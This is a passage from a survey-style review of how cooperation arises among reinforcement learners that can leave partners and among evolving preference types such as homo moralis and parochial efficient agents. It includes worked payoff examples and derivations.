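### Learning when to leave

In Leung and Turrini's (2024) *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, agents can leave a partner but cannot choose the next one. Twenty agents play 20 rounds per episode. Before each round, every agent decides whether to stay with its partner or leave, and the program randomly pairs those without a partner. The payoffs are the same as in the first experiment, except that exploiting a cooperator earns 5. Earlier studies had shown that cooperation can survive in this setting if every agent has to follow out-for-tat. Leung and Turrini wanted to know whether selfish learners would find such a rule on their own.

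Many agents learned out-for-tat, the strategy of leaving a partner who defects, long before they learned to cooperate. During the first 500 episodes the agents learned to defect and changed partners most of the time. By episode 3,000 many of them were following out-for-tat or always staying, though most still defected. Mutual cooperation became more common than mutual defection only around episode 20,000. After 100,000 episodes nearly 80% of agents cooperated, and in longer runs the figure levelled off at about 85%. When the program ignored the agents' choices and paired them at random, defection became dominant.

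Leung and Turrini suggest that agents learn out-for-tat first because it is easy to learn. An agent gains by staying with a cooperator whatever it does, and loses nothing by leaving a defector. But it gains from cooperating only when enough partners will stay because of it. By the end of training, nearly half the agents combined out-for-tat with either tit for tat or constant cooperation. Many of the others never left a partner, even one that defected.

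The researchers also ran the experiment with out-for-tat as a compulsory rule, so the agents did not have to discover it. Cooperation grew faster and stabilized earlier, but it ended at a similar level, with a little over 80% of agents cooperating.

These agents know more about strangers than the agents in most evolutionary models where agents can leave their partners. When the program gives an agent a new partner, the agent can see what that partner did in its last game with somebody else. A tit-for-tat agent will therefore defect at once against a defector that has just left another partner. This makes hit-and-run defection much less rewarding, so the experiment doesn't show that learners can cooperate with partners they know nothing about.

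*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies learners that have no information about a new partner. These agents learn to stay after their first interactions whatever the partner did, and to follow out-for-tat only later in the partnership. Staying makes sense if new partners tend to defect at first, as they do in the trust-building equilibria of the evolutionary models, because an agent that left after the first defection would never reach the later cooperation.

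Agents also learn out-for-tat on networks. *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, by Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, simulates 1,000 agents with about 30 neighbours each. The agents learn when to keep or cut a link, but they copy whether to cooperate from their neighbours, and are more likely to copy those with higher payoffs. Out-for-tat became the main rule in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. When agents could change links often enough compared with how often they copied each other, the whole population came to cooperate.

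With slower rewiring, many agents still kept every link, which hindered full cooperation. One likely reason is that two linked defectors earn 0 from each other, the same as an agent gets when it loses a link without a replacement. A defector gets no signal that leaving is better unless a new partner happens to cooperate. *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan, Leung and Turrini, 2025) also reports full cooperation, among agents that learn both their moves and their links.

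### How much agents need to see

In the first experiment, every agent could see everyone else's last action, which is a strong assumption for a large population. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues kept the same payoffs and one-sided picking but let agents remember only what others had done to them. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20% when only the agent that picked learned from the game about whom to pick. It rose above 40% when the picked agent learned this too, but exploitation remained a serious problem.

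The agents with this limited memory became conservative, picking only 1.5 different partners per episode on average because they had information about few others. This left them vulnerable when a familiar partner began to defect.

The outcome changed when the program randomly chose a third agent to witness each game and remember both moves. Each agent witnessed about one game per round, so it learned two more actions per round than from its own games alone. The average number of different partners rose to 4.26, and in populations of 30 agents, over 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation after about 17,000 episodes. With 50 agents, the figure was about 85%, and adding a second witness raised it above 90%.

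In another test, agents used the full public record with some probability and their own memory otherwise. A 30% chance was enough for about 85% mutual cooperation, and higher chances mainly helped the population reach that level sooner. Partner choice clearly depends on information about third parties, but fairly little seems to be enough, at least in populations of this size.

### Exploration

Learners need some exploration to discover cooperation, but too much random action damages an agent's own record. Anastassacos and colleagues found that populations that explored more went through the four phases faster but ended up less cooperative, while those that explored less failed to reach a cooperative phase even in twice as many episodes.

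Leung and colleagues found much the same in the experiment with witnesses. Their agents normally acted at random 1% of the time, and mutual cooperation began to rise sharply at about episode 12,500. When agents acted at random 0.5% of the time, the rise began at about episode 25,000. At 5% it began sooner, but mutual cooperation stayed below 80%. More of these agents learned to cooperate with everyone, including defectors, which made the population easier to exploit.

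The two results are consistent if exploration helps only while most agents defect. An agent that cooperates at random can then discover something better. Once most agents cooperate, random defection is harmful because it exploits a good partner and leads tit-for-tat agents to defect in response.

Agents can avoid some of this conflict by exploring less as they become more certain. Leung and Turrini's agents use Boltzmann exploration, in which an agent is less likely to take the apparently worse action the worse it looks. With their settings, an agent takes that action about 27% of the time if its estimated value is 1 lower and 0.7% of the time if it is 5 lower. Cooperating pairs therefore become steadier as the agents learn how valuable the pairs are. Leung and Turrini warn that cooperation might not settle in the same way if the rate of exploration were constant.

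### When partner choice pushes learners towards cooperation

Russell and colleagues replaced simulation with a mathematical analysis of policy-gradient learners. Each agent has one probability of cooperating, which it uses in every round whatever its partner has done, and adjusts according to its rewards after a fixed number of rounds. The agents also don't choose whether to stay with a partner. The researchers impose one of four rules on everybody: pairs follow out-for-tat, stay together only if both partners defected, always stay together, or always switch. Because these agents can't retaliate, an agent can gain from cooperating only by getting a better partner later.

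Their condition for two rounds takes only a few steps to derive. Let *y* be a possible partner's probability of cooperating, and let *μ* and *V* be the mean and variance of *y* across the population. As before, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by *c*, and a partner's cooperation raises it by *b*.

Suppose that pairs follow out-for-tat. If the agent defects in the first round, it always gets a new partner, which cooperates with probability *μ* on average. If it cooperates, it keeps its first partner when that partner also cooperated, which has probability *y*, and otherwise gets a new one. The chance that its second-round partner cooperates is then the average, over all possible first partners, of

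*y* × *y* + (1 − *y*) × *μ*.

Since the average of *y*² is *μ*² + *V*, this comes to *μ* + *V*. Cooperating in the first round therefore makes the second partner more likely to cooperate by exactly *V*, which is worth *b* × *V*. In the second round cooperating costs another *c* and brings nothing, because the encounter ends there. The total gain from cooperating is

*b* × *V* − 2*c*.

If *b* = 20 and *c* = 1, and half the agents cooperate 10% of the time and half 90%, the variance is 0.16. The gain is then 3.2 − 2, or 1.2, and the agents learn to cooperate more. If half cooperate 40% of the time and half 60%, the average is the same but the variance is only 0.01, so the gain is 0.2 − 2, or −1.8, and they learn to defect. A partner that has just cooperated has an 82% chance of doing so again in the first population, compared with 50% for a new partner. In the second population the chance is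 only 52%, so keeping a cooperative partner hardly helps.

The variance *V* can't exceed one quarter, so the formula requires *b* to be more than 8*c*. Russell and colleagues give a weaker requirement, 4*c*, which would be right if only the first round counted, because a cooperator in that round gives up *c* once and gets back *b* × *V*.

Longer encounters bring the requirement closer to 4*c*. In every round except the last, cooperating returns at least *b* × *V* in the following round. With *H* rounds, the proof in the paper puts the total gain at no less than

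(*H* − 1) × (*b* × *V* − *c*) − *c*.

At the maximum variance, the expression is positive if *b* exceeds 6*c* for three rounds, or about 4.4*c* for ten. It leaves out all benefits after the following round, so cooperation may gain at lower values of *b*.

### Why keeping defectors together works

The same example shows why the reverse rule, which keeps only pairs of defectors together, matches out-for-tat over two rounds. In the population with agents at 10% and 90%, the chance that an agent's second-round partner cooperates depends on the rule and the agent's first move as follows.

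| Rule | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Out-for-tat | 66% | 50% |
| Stay only if both defected | 50% | 34% |
| Always stay | 50% | 50% |
| Always switch | 50% | 50% |

A learner responds only to the gap, which is 16 percentage points in both cases, even though out-for-tat raises the first figure and its reverse lowers the second.

Over longer encounters, the two rules no longer have the same effect on every agent. For an agent in this population that cooperates 10% of the time, a third round under out-for-tat adds only 0.16 to the value of cooperating in the first, because the agent will probably defect in the second round and lose any good partner it has found. Under the reverse rule, a third round adds 1.44, because the agent's next defection will probably keep it with a bad partner. The equations therefore imply that the reverse rule gives habitual defectors a stronger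 reason to change. However, agents would have little reason to choose this rule. Leung and Turrini's learners were free to adopt it, but they mostly settled on out-for-tat or always staying.

Always staying with the same partner doesn't help cooperation here because agents can't respond to what their partners do. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin study selfish gradient learners in repeated games where agents can respond, and find that stable pairs still typically fail to reach the best outcome. Brief encounters in a population can reverse the direction of learning, and selfish learners in large populations can reach optimal payoffs when partner choice is flexible.

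### Why cooperation stops short

Russell and colleagues prove that average learning never leads to full cooperation, even where the gain is positive at the start. In the two-round case, the gain is the same for every agent, so they all begin to cooperate more. As the less cooperative agents catch up, the variance falls, and learning stops when *b* × *V* drops to 2*c*.

In the example with *b* = 20 and *c* = 1, that happens when the variance reaches 0.1. According to their equation, the agents that started at 10% would stop at about 31%, and those that started at 90% would stop at about 95%. Average cooperation would rise only from 50% to 63%. As in the evolutionary models of choosiness, the reward for cooperating shrinks as partners become more alike.

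### Luck and the learning rate

The calculation so far assumes that each agent follows its average reward, whereas a real learner responds to the rewards it received in particular episodes. Russell and colleagues add this randomness with a second equation, which describes how chance causes the agents' probabilities to spread out over time. Under all four rules, the equation closely matched simulations of 1,000 agents playing two rounds per episode, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.1.

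These simulations began with probabilities spread around 50% and a variance of 0.05. The gain from cooperating was therefore 0.15 − 0.2, or −0.05, so learning would, on average, have pushed everyone towards defection. Yet under out-for-tat and its reverse, a cluster of agents that nearly always cooperated formed alongside a cluster of defectors.

The way these agents learn helps explain this. No payoff in this version of the game is negative, so an agent becomes more likely to repeat any action it takes, especially if the reward was high. Luck alone can therefore make identical agents differ in their probability of cooperating. The variance in that probability has to rise only from 0.05 to about 0.067 before cooperating earns more than defecting on average. An agent whose probability is close to 0% or 100% learns slowly, so it tends to stay there. Luck also makes agents differ when pairs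 always stay together or always switch partners, but under those rules cooperating never earns more than defecting, and defection takes over.

The variance condition therefore predicts which way average learning pushes a population at a given moment, but not where a population of lucky and unlucky learners will end up. The researchers prove that a long-run distribution exists and expect that there can be more than one, so the result can depend on the starting population.

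The learning rate sets how far an agent moves after each episode, and so controls how much luck matters. Doubling it doubles the average change per episode but quadruples the variance of the random change. An agent then needs half as many episodes to move a given distance on average, and luck adds about twice as much variance over that distance.

To show the effect, Russell and colleagues started every agent at 50%, so the initial variance was 0. With a low learning rate, the agents stayed similar and drifted towards defection together. With a higher rate, luck made them different enough for out-for-tat to work, and a cooperating cluster formed.

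A higher learning rate isn't always better. If the variance is already large enough, a sufficiently low rate guarantees that average cooperation will rise at first, because random fluctuations are then too small to outweigh the average change. In the experiment with witnesses, Leung and colleagues found that a higher learning rate sped up learning but kept mutual cooperation below 80%, much as extra exploration did. Fast learning seems most useful for creating differences between agents that start out alike.

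### What these agents look for in a partner

None of these populations contains groups or group markers, so their agents can't have an in-group preference. Agents that choose their own partners choose mainly based on the partners' past behavior. They also don't prefer partners that behave as they do. In the second phase of the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, most agents defected, yet they increasingly picked cooperators rather than other defectors.

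The closest thing to favouritism in these experiments is loyalty to particular individuals. Some agents never leave a partner, and agents that can draw only on their own experience keep returning to the same few partners. The picking network of Anastassacos and colleagues has a separate input for each of the other agents, so it could in principle learn to favour one of them whatever that agent did last. Such attachments would come from games the agents had played together, so a newcomer couldn't gain them by belonging to the right group, even though a few agents that kept picking one another might look like a group to an observer.

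## Which preferences evolve when partners are assigned

The learners in those experiments pursued their own material payoff because their programmers had set the reward equal to it. Agents shaped by evolution may instead care about a partner's payoff, dislike exploiting others or favour their own type, and selection determines which of these preferences spread. Economists first studied this question in populations where agents cannot choose whom they meet. Their results show how far cooperation can evolve without partner choice.

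### The indirect evolutionary approach

Most of this work uses the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. It starts with a population containing given shares of each preference type. Some outside process, usually chance, sorts the agents into pairs. Each agent takes the action that maximises its utility, given what it knows about its partner and how it expects the partner to act. The two actions determine the pair's material payoffs, and types with higher average payoffs gain a larger share of the population. The cycle then repeats with the new shares.

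Selection acts on preferences only through the behaviour they cause, hence the word "indirect". If two types behave alike, they earn the same payoff and neither can drive out the other, even if their motives differ.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, use a common test of whether a preference can last. They take a population of residents who all have that preference and add a few mutants with another one. The residents' preference is evolutionarily stable against the mutants' preference if, when mutants are rare enough, residents earn more than mutants in every equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each type maximizes its own utility given how the others play. No preference can pass this test against every mutant, because some mutants will behave like the residents. The results therefore concern mutants that behave differently.

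### Visible and hidden preferences

Whether a preference spreads can depend on whether partners can see it. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya paired agents at random and varied how well they could observe each other's preferences. According to Wang and Wu's summary, only efficient play can survive when preferences are perfectly visible, and self-interested play prevails when they are completely hidden. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, efficient play means mutual cooperation and self-interested play means mutual defection.

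For example, suppose a conditional cooperator faces our payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, and dislikes exploiting a cooperator so much that it values the payoff of 4 at only 2. Its utilities are then as follows.

| Conditional cooperator's utility | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 2 | 1 |

A conditional cooperator wants to do whatever its partner does, as in a Stag Hunt. If preferences are visible, it knows that a selfish partner will defect, so it defects too and both get 1. Two conditional cooperators can both cooperate and get 3, though they could also both defect out of mutual distrust. Assuming they cooperate, a conditional cooperator does as well as a selfish agent against selfish partners and better against its own kind, so it can invade even when very rare. The same kind of mutant can invade any population that plays inefficiently, because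 it copies the residents when it meets them and plays efficiently with its own type.

If preferences are hidden, a conditional cooperator has to treat all partners alike. Let *x* be the share of conditional cooperators, and suppose all the other conditional cooperators cooperate. Cooperating then gives a conditional cooperator an average utility of 3*x*, and defecting gives it 2*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + *x*. It prefers to cooperate only if *x* is more than one half. But selfish agents, which defect against everyone, always earn 1 more than agents that cooperate with everyone, so the share of selfish agents grows until *x* is too low for conditional cooperators to prefer cooperating. The table gives average material payoffs at two points.

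| Conditional cooperators in the population | Visible: conditional | Visible: selfish | Hidden: conditional | Hidden: selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

In this example the conditional cooperators don't die out, because once they all defect they earn as much as anyone else. Their preference survives without affecting what they do. But in a model by Güth and Kliemt (1998), which Wang and Wu cite, conditional cooperators can't survive when nobody can see their type.

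Real agents would usually know something about their partners' preferences, but not everything. Dekel and colleagues found that their two results also hold when preferences are nearly visible or nearly hidden, although the nearly hidden case depends on the kind of signal agents receive. In a strict Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection, either agent would lose material payoff by changing its own action alone. Dekel and colleagues found that such an equilibrium can become unstable if agents sometimes receive a signal that fully reveals a partner's preferences, even if they receive it very rarely. Pardo (2017) shows in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that when the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, no matter how often agents receive it.

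### Preferences about who the partner is

Our conditional cooperator's preferences depend on what its partner does, not on its partner's type, so it cooperates with agents that cooperate unconditionally. These agents earn 3 in a population of conditional cooperators, the same as the residents, so their share can grow by chance. Once they make up more than two thirds of the population, a selfish mutant that exploits them earns more than 3 on average and can invade.

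An agent whose utility depends on its partner's type can avoid this problem. Suppose it prefers to cooperate with its own type and is selfish towards all others. It gets 4 from every unconditional cooperator it meets and gives 0 in return, so unconditional cooperators can't spread among such agents. According to Wang and Wu, Herold and Kuzmics showed in *Evolutionary Stability of Discrimination under Observability* (2009) that discriminating types are evolutionarily stable when agents can see each other's types perfectly or almost perfectly.

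The agent in this example has an in-group preference because it treats its own type better for being its own type, but it must play with whomever it meets. If two such types share a population, each cooperates with its own members and defects against the other type. With shares of 60% and 40%, the larger type gets an average payoff of 2.2 and the smaller 1.8, so the larger type grows even though its members are no more cooperative than those of the smaller type.

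Avataneo's working paper *The Evolutionary Success of Moral Universalism vs Moral Particularism* (2026) also allows preferences to depend on the partner's type. Universalists extend the same moral concern to everybody, while particularists reserve it for some. Wang and Wu report that in this model evolution favours universalism when agents are unlikely to interact with the same partner again, and particularism when they are likely to. If the result carries over to agents that can leave their partners, rules such as out-for-tat would support cooperation by making good partnerships last, but would also favour particularism by doing so.

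### Homo moralis

In Alger and Weibull's model, preferences are hidden, but agents may meet their own preference type more often than they would by chance. They take this assortativity, *r*, as given and define it as a resident's chance of meeting a resident minus a mutant's chance of meeting a resident, when mutants are very rare. Residents then nearly always meet residents, so a mutant's chance of meeting another mutant is about *r*.

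In the working-paper version, Alger and Weibull (2012) trace assortativity to common ancestors. Assortativity is positive whenever two partners may have inherited their preferences from the same biological or cultural source. For siblings, *r* is one half. People who deal mostly with relatives, neighbours or members of their own religion therefore tend to meet people with similar preferences, without having to recognise them.

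The preference that evolution favours in this model belongs to an agent that Alger and Weibull call homo moralis. Its utility is

(1 − *k*) × (its own payoff) + *k* × (its payoff if its partner acted as it does).

The number *k*, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality of homo moralis. At 0 the agent is purely selfish, and at 1 it follows a version of Kant's rule that people should act only in ways they could want everybody to act. The main theorem states that homo moralis with *k* = *r* is evolutionarily stable against every type that would behave differently as a rare mutant, provided that homo moralis has only one best response to its own behaviour. Alger and Weibull also show that, if mutation can produce agents committed to any possible action, mutants can invade any resident population that has a single settled way of behaving and behaves differently from this homo moralis.

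With our Prisoner's Dilemma and *k* = 0.5, the utilities of homo moralis are as follows.

| Homo moralis's utility | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1.5 |
| Defect | 2.5 | 1 |

When *k* is one half, homo moralis values defecting against a cooperator at 2.5, which is half of the 4 it would get by doing so plus half of the 1 it would get if both defected. Cooperating is better by 0.5 whatever the partner does. For any *k*, the difference is 3*k* − 1, so homo moralis cooperates if *k* exceeds one third. Since *k* evolves to equal *r*, *r* must also exceed one third. The rule *r* × *b* > *c* gives the same threshold for agents that cooperate or defect without having preferences.

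Hidden preferences led to defection under random pairing because a selfish mutant could benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating itself. With *r* = 0.5, however, half of a rare selfish mutant's partners are other selfish mutants. It gets 4 from each resident that cooperates and 1 from each fellow mutant, an average of 2.5, while the residents get 3. The mutant loses because it is matched with its own kind so often, even though nobody recognises or punishes it.

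The mutant's average of 2.5 is also the utility that homo moralis attaches to defecting against a cooperator. The two are equal whenever *k* equals *r*. Homo moralis chooses the action with the highest utility, which is therefore also the action that would earn a rare mutant the most, so no mutant can do better by acting differently. Selfish residents lack this protection because they all defect and earn 1, while a rare mutant that cooperates meets another like itself half the time and earns 1.5 on average.

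When *r* is below one third, homo moralis defects like a selfish agent, so selfish preferences can survive some assortativity. They also survive at any *r* if an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what its partner does, because the moral and selfish actions are then the same.

Morality can also lead to partial cooperation. Alger and Weibull work through a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 7 for exploiting a cooperator and 2 for being exploited. Defecting gains an agent 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so it is more tempting when others cooperate more. Homo moralis always defects up to *k* = 0.25 and always cooperates from *k* = 2/3. In between, it cooperates with probability (4*k* − 1)/(1 + *k*), which is 2/3 at *k* = 0.5.

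### Morality or altruism

Homo moralis differs from an altruist, which values its partner's payoff. In the Stag Hunt, an efficient agent that expects its partner to hunt the hare will do the same, because their payoffs then total 2 instead of 1. A homo moralis with *k* = 1 still hunts the stag and gets nothing, because it would earn 3 if both hunted the stag.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) dispute which of the two preferences evolution favours. In *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, they give a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main result and a way to repair it. They also show that the result fails if the two partners can coordinate on different actions, or if equilibria can involve random choice. If random choice is possible, any stable preference would have to lead to the same behaviour as an ordinary altruist's.

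Observing cooperation in a game like our Prisoner's Dilemma can't settle the dispute over motive. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so an altruist that gives its partner's payoff a weight of *r* cooperates when 3*r* exceeds 1, and homo moralis cooperates under the same condition. The more basic conclusion, that assortative matching can support cooperation among agents with hidden preferences, holds on either account.

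### When the sorting can change

Homo moralis adapts to a fixed *r*. In *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, Newton (2017) lets *r* evolve too, arguing that genes and culture are both likely to influence how assortatively agents meet. He finds that Alger and Weibull's main result then no longer holds. Behaviour becomes unstable if it isn't a Nash equilibrium, meaning that an agent could raise its material payoff by changing its own action alone, or if it is Pareto-inefficient, meaning that some alternative would make at least one agent better off and none worse off.

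No outcome is therefore stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If everybody cooperates, a rare mutant that defects and pairs at random will meet almost only cooperators and earn nearly 4. If everybody defects, a rare mutant that cooperates and meets only its own type earns 3 while the others earn 1. Random mixtures of the two actions are also unstable, because an agent can always gain 1 by defecting instead of cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium, so neither kind of mutant would earn more than the others.

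The mutant that breaks up universal defection succeeds because it both cooperates and pairs with its own type. Neither trait would be enough alone, since a rare cooperator that pairs at random earns almost 0, and a defector that meets only other defectors earns no more than the residents. Wang and Wu draw a similar lesson from Newton's work, that Kantian preferences can prevail if combined with parochialism in the matching.

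An earlier paper by Robert Frank, from 1987, asks whether a purely self-interested person would choose to have a conscience. Its agents interact only once and have imperfect information about each other. Frank fixes what agents can learn about possible partners, and this information leads similar agents to pair up. As Wang and Wu describe his findings, a type succeeds if it can commit itself to a course of action and can identify partners that are committed too.

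A made-up example shows how accurate that recognition has to be. Suppose half the agents are committed to cooperating and half are selfish, and each shows a sign of its type that is right 80% of the time. All agents prefer partners that look trustworthy, so the trustworthy-looking agents pair with one another, and the rest pair among themselves. A committed agent then has a committed partner in 68% of its games, and a selfish agent has one in 32%, so *r* is 0.36. With our payoffs, committed agents average 2.04 and selfish agents 1.96.

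The committed agents keep this advantage only while they make up between one third and two thirds of the population. If 90% of agents are committed, 69% of those that look untrustworthy are committed too, so a selfish agent loses little by ending up among them. If only 10% are committed, 69% of the agents that look trustworthy are selfish. A population that starts with more than a third committed therefore moves towards two thirds, and the two types coexist even though the sign of trustworthiness is imperfect. A population that starts with less than a third committed ends up entirely selfish.

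### What fixed matching leaves out

Alger and Weibull note that their agents cannot choose partners, because the agents do not control the matching process and preferences are private. They leave partner choice out because it would require further assumptions about information, strategy and how agents find each other. Agents in the model of Dekel and colleagues are also assigned partners, in their case at random, so a preference can affect how an agent treats its partner but not who that partner is.

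That limit greatly lowers a rare type's payoff. If 1% of the population are visible conditional cooperators, they earn an average of only 1.02 under random pairing, because 99% of their partners are selfish. If they could turn those partners down and find one another, they would earn 3 however few they were. Hidden types would have more difficulty finding one another, unless some visible marker happened to correlate with their preferences.

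Partner choice also removes the fixed *r* to which homo moralis adapts. If preferences influence who meets whom, *r* depends on which preferences are in the population and changes as they spread. A preference for one's own type, such as that of Wang and Wu's parochial efficient types, then determines how an agent treats the partners it meets and can also keep it away from other types.

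## Which preferences win when agents choose partners and can see their types

In Wang and Wu's model, revised in August 2026, agents choose their own partners from a population so large that no single agent affects the averages. Every agent ends up in a pair, and all pairs play the same symmetric game. An agent's utility can depend on both partners' actions and on its partner's preference type. The following results assume that agents can see each other's types.

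We can call the unnamed actions in one of their examples "support" and "lead". The table gives the material payoff of the agent on the left.

| Support or lead | Partner supports | Partner leads |
|---|---|---|
| Support | *w* | 2 |
| Lead | 8 | 3 |

The results hold for any payoff *w* above 0 and below 5. A pair earns the most, 10 in total, when one agent supports and the other leads. Two leaders earn 6 between them, and two supporters earn 2*w*, which is less than 10. If *w* is more than 3, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a pair earns more when one agent cooperates than when both do.

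### Agreements that partners will keep

Two agents in this game could toss a coin to decide who leads, and each would then average 5. Nobody enforces such agreements, so Wang and Wu allow only those that both partners want to keep. An agreement assigns an action to each agent, possibly at random, and each agent learns only its own assignment. The agreement is a correlated equilibrium if neither agent can raise its expected utility by doing something else while its partner complies.

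Two efficient agents, whose utility is the pair's total payoff, will keep the coin-toss agreement. If the agent that should support leads instead, the total falls from 10 to 6, and if the one that should lead supports instead, it falls to 2*w*. Two selfish agents won't keep it, because the one that should support can get 3 instead of 2 by leading. They will keep only an agreement for both to lead.

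In a stable outcome, every pair follows this kind of agreement, and no two agents could both gain utility by leaving their partners to make one with each other.

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, an efficient agent has a utility of 4 with a selfish partner and 6 with another efficient agent. Two efficient agents with selfish partners would therefore leave them for each other, so no stable outcome contains such mixed pairs. Two selfish agents would both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but neither would keep a promise to cooperate. The population therefore divides into efficient pairs that earn 3 each and selfish pairs that earn 1 each. Under random pairing, selfish agents would exploit efficient agents until the efficient agents died out.

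In a small group there may be no stable outcome. Suppose Ann most wants to pair with Bob, Bob with Carol, and Carol with Ann. Whichever two pair up, one of them would rather be with the person left out, who would agree because nobody wants to be alone. Wang and Wu prove that in their large population a stable outcome exists for every game and every finite mix of types.

A type is evolutionarily dominant in a game if it earns on average at least as much material payoff as any single rival type, in every stable outcome and at every population share. It is dominated if some rival never earns less than it does and, at every share, earns more in at least one stable outcome. Alger and Weibull test a preference only against rare mutants, whereas a dominant type has to do well both when it is common and when it is rare, although it can tie with its rival.

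### Why selfish and efficient agents can lose

When selfish agents play the game in the table, they all lead and get 3 each. Parochial efficient agents value only interactions with their own type, and within those they value the pair's total payoff. They pair with one another, share the two roles and average 5. Selfish agents can't attract them as partners, because they place no value on interactions with another type. Parochial efficient agents therefore average 5 while selfish agents get 3, whatever the shares of the two types in the population.

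Wang and Wu prove that the selfish type is dominant if the game has an efficient agreement that selfish agents will keep, and dominated if it doesn't. The Stag Hunt has such an agreement, because two selfish agents that are hunting hare for a payoff of 1 each can leave their partners and hunt the stag together for 3 each, and neither will then want to go back to hare. Selfish agents that can choose partners and make agreements therefore reach the better outcome from any starting point, whereas under random pairing they reach it only when more than a third of them already cooperate.

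Efficient agents have the opposite weakness. They don't care how a payoff is divided, so an efficient agent that supports a leader has a utility of 10 even though it gets only 2. Suppose half the population is efficient and the other half keeps efficient agreements but prefers a larger payoff for itself. A fifth of each type is in mixed pairs, in which the efficient agent always supports and its partner always leads. Everyone else is paired with their own type and averages 5. The efficient agents average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4, and the other type averages 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6.

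This outcome is stable because the exploited agents already have the highest utility they can get, so they have no reason to leave. Other outcomes are also stable. With no mixed pairs, both types would average 5, and with more mixed pairs, the gap between their averages would be wider. The model doesn't determine which of these outcomes a population would reach, but the efficient agents don't average more than the other type in any of them.

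Whether this weakness matters depends on the game. The efficient type is dominant if every efficient pair of actions pays both partners equally, and otherwise it is dominated. The games discussed so far give these results:

| Game | Selfish type | Efficient type |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 0, 4, 1) | Dominated | Dominant |
| Stag Hunt (3, 0, 1, 1) | Dominant | Dominant |
| Support or lead | Dominated | Dominated |

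In the two games that most research on cooperation uses, agents that care about the pair's total payoff are not outcompeted, even without a preference for their own type, as long as they can see which partners share their concern and are free to choose them.

### Why a compromise between the two also fails

An agent could instead add a fraction *β* of its partner's payoff to its own, with *β* between 0 and 1. In the game where cooperating takes *c* from an agent's own payoff and gives its partner *b*, such an agent cooperates only if *β* × *b* is more than *c*. With *β* = 0.5, *c* = 1 and *b* = 1.5, it defects, even though mutual cooperation would leave both partners 0.5 better off.

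Whatever the fraction, some value of *b* is large enough to make mutual cooperation efficient but too small for the agent to cooperate. Wang and Wu state generally that for every *β* between 0 and 1, the type is dominated in some game. Raising *β* to 1 solves this problem but makes the agent an efficient type, which will accept the worse side of an unequal split.

Under fixed assortativity, by contrast, an altruist with the right weight on its partner's payoff could do well in the same game, since *r* × *b* > *c* was enough to make cooperation advantageous. Wang and Wu point out that partner choice removes this protection, because members of a rival type can create their own assortment by choosing each other. If there is any inefficiency among the altruists, they then earn less than the rivals.

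The same argument shows that a type is dominated if, among the agreements two of its members would keep, the one with the highest total utility wastes material payoff. To prove this, Wang and Wu let the type's members pair with one another and follow that agreement, using a coin toss to make it fair. No two of them can leave and both do better, since that would require an agreement with a higher total utility. Parochial efficient rivals pair among themselves, waste nothing and earn more. If a population consists of a single dominant type, almost all of its pairs must therefore play efficiently.

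Dekel and colleagues' similar result for random pairing covers only pairs in which both agents of a type behave alike. An earlier version of Wang and Wu's model, from March 2025, illustrates the difference with a game that has three actions, A, B and C. Two agents that play B get 3 each, and an agent that plays A against C gets 2 while its partner gets 8. Under Dekel and colleagues' conditions, a population that plays B can resist invasion, because 3 is the most that two agents can each get by acting alike. If mutants can choose one another as partners, and one plays A while the other plays C, they average 5.

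### The two types that win

Wang and Wu identify two classes of preferences that are dominant in every game the model allows. Both rank one concern strictly above another, whereas the failed compromise added the two together. All material payoffs in the formulas are positive, which the modeller can ensure by adding the same constant to each.

A morally constrained selfish agent cares first about efficiency and then about itself. Its utility is

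its own payoff if the pair's actions are efficient, and 0 otherwise.

A parochial efficient agent cares first about its partner's type and then about efficiency. Its utility is

the sum of both payoffs if its partner is of its own type, and 0 otherwise.

In the game of supporting and leading, their utilities are as follows.

| Own action, partner's action | Morally constrained selfish | Parochial efficient, with its own type | Parochial efficient, with another type |
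|---|---|---|---|
| Support, support | 0 | 2*w* | 0 |
| Support, lead | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Lead, support | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Lead, lead | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Two morally constrained selfish agents will keep the coin-toss agreement that two selfish agents would break. The agent that has to support could get a material payoff of 3 by leading instead, but it attaches no value to that payoff because having two leaders is inefficient. It therefore supports and gets 2 this time, but averages 5 across tosses.

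The proof that this type is dominant extends the example to all games. Let *m* be the most that a pair can earn in total. Wang and Wu first show that two agents of the type can always find an efficient agreement that both will keep. If they toss a coin for the roles, each earns *m*/2 on average. If some agents of the type were earning less than that, any two of them could leave their partners and make this agreement, so in a stable outcome practically none of them earns less. Because no pair earns more than *m*, the average over the whole population can't exceed *m*/2, so if this type averages at least *m*/2, its rival can average at most *m*/2.

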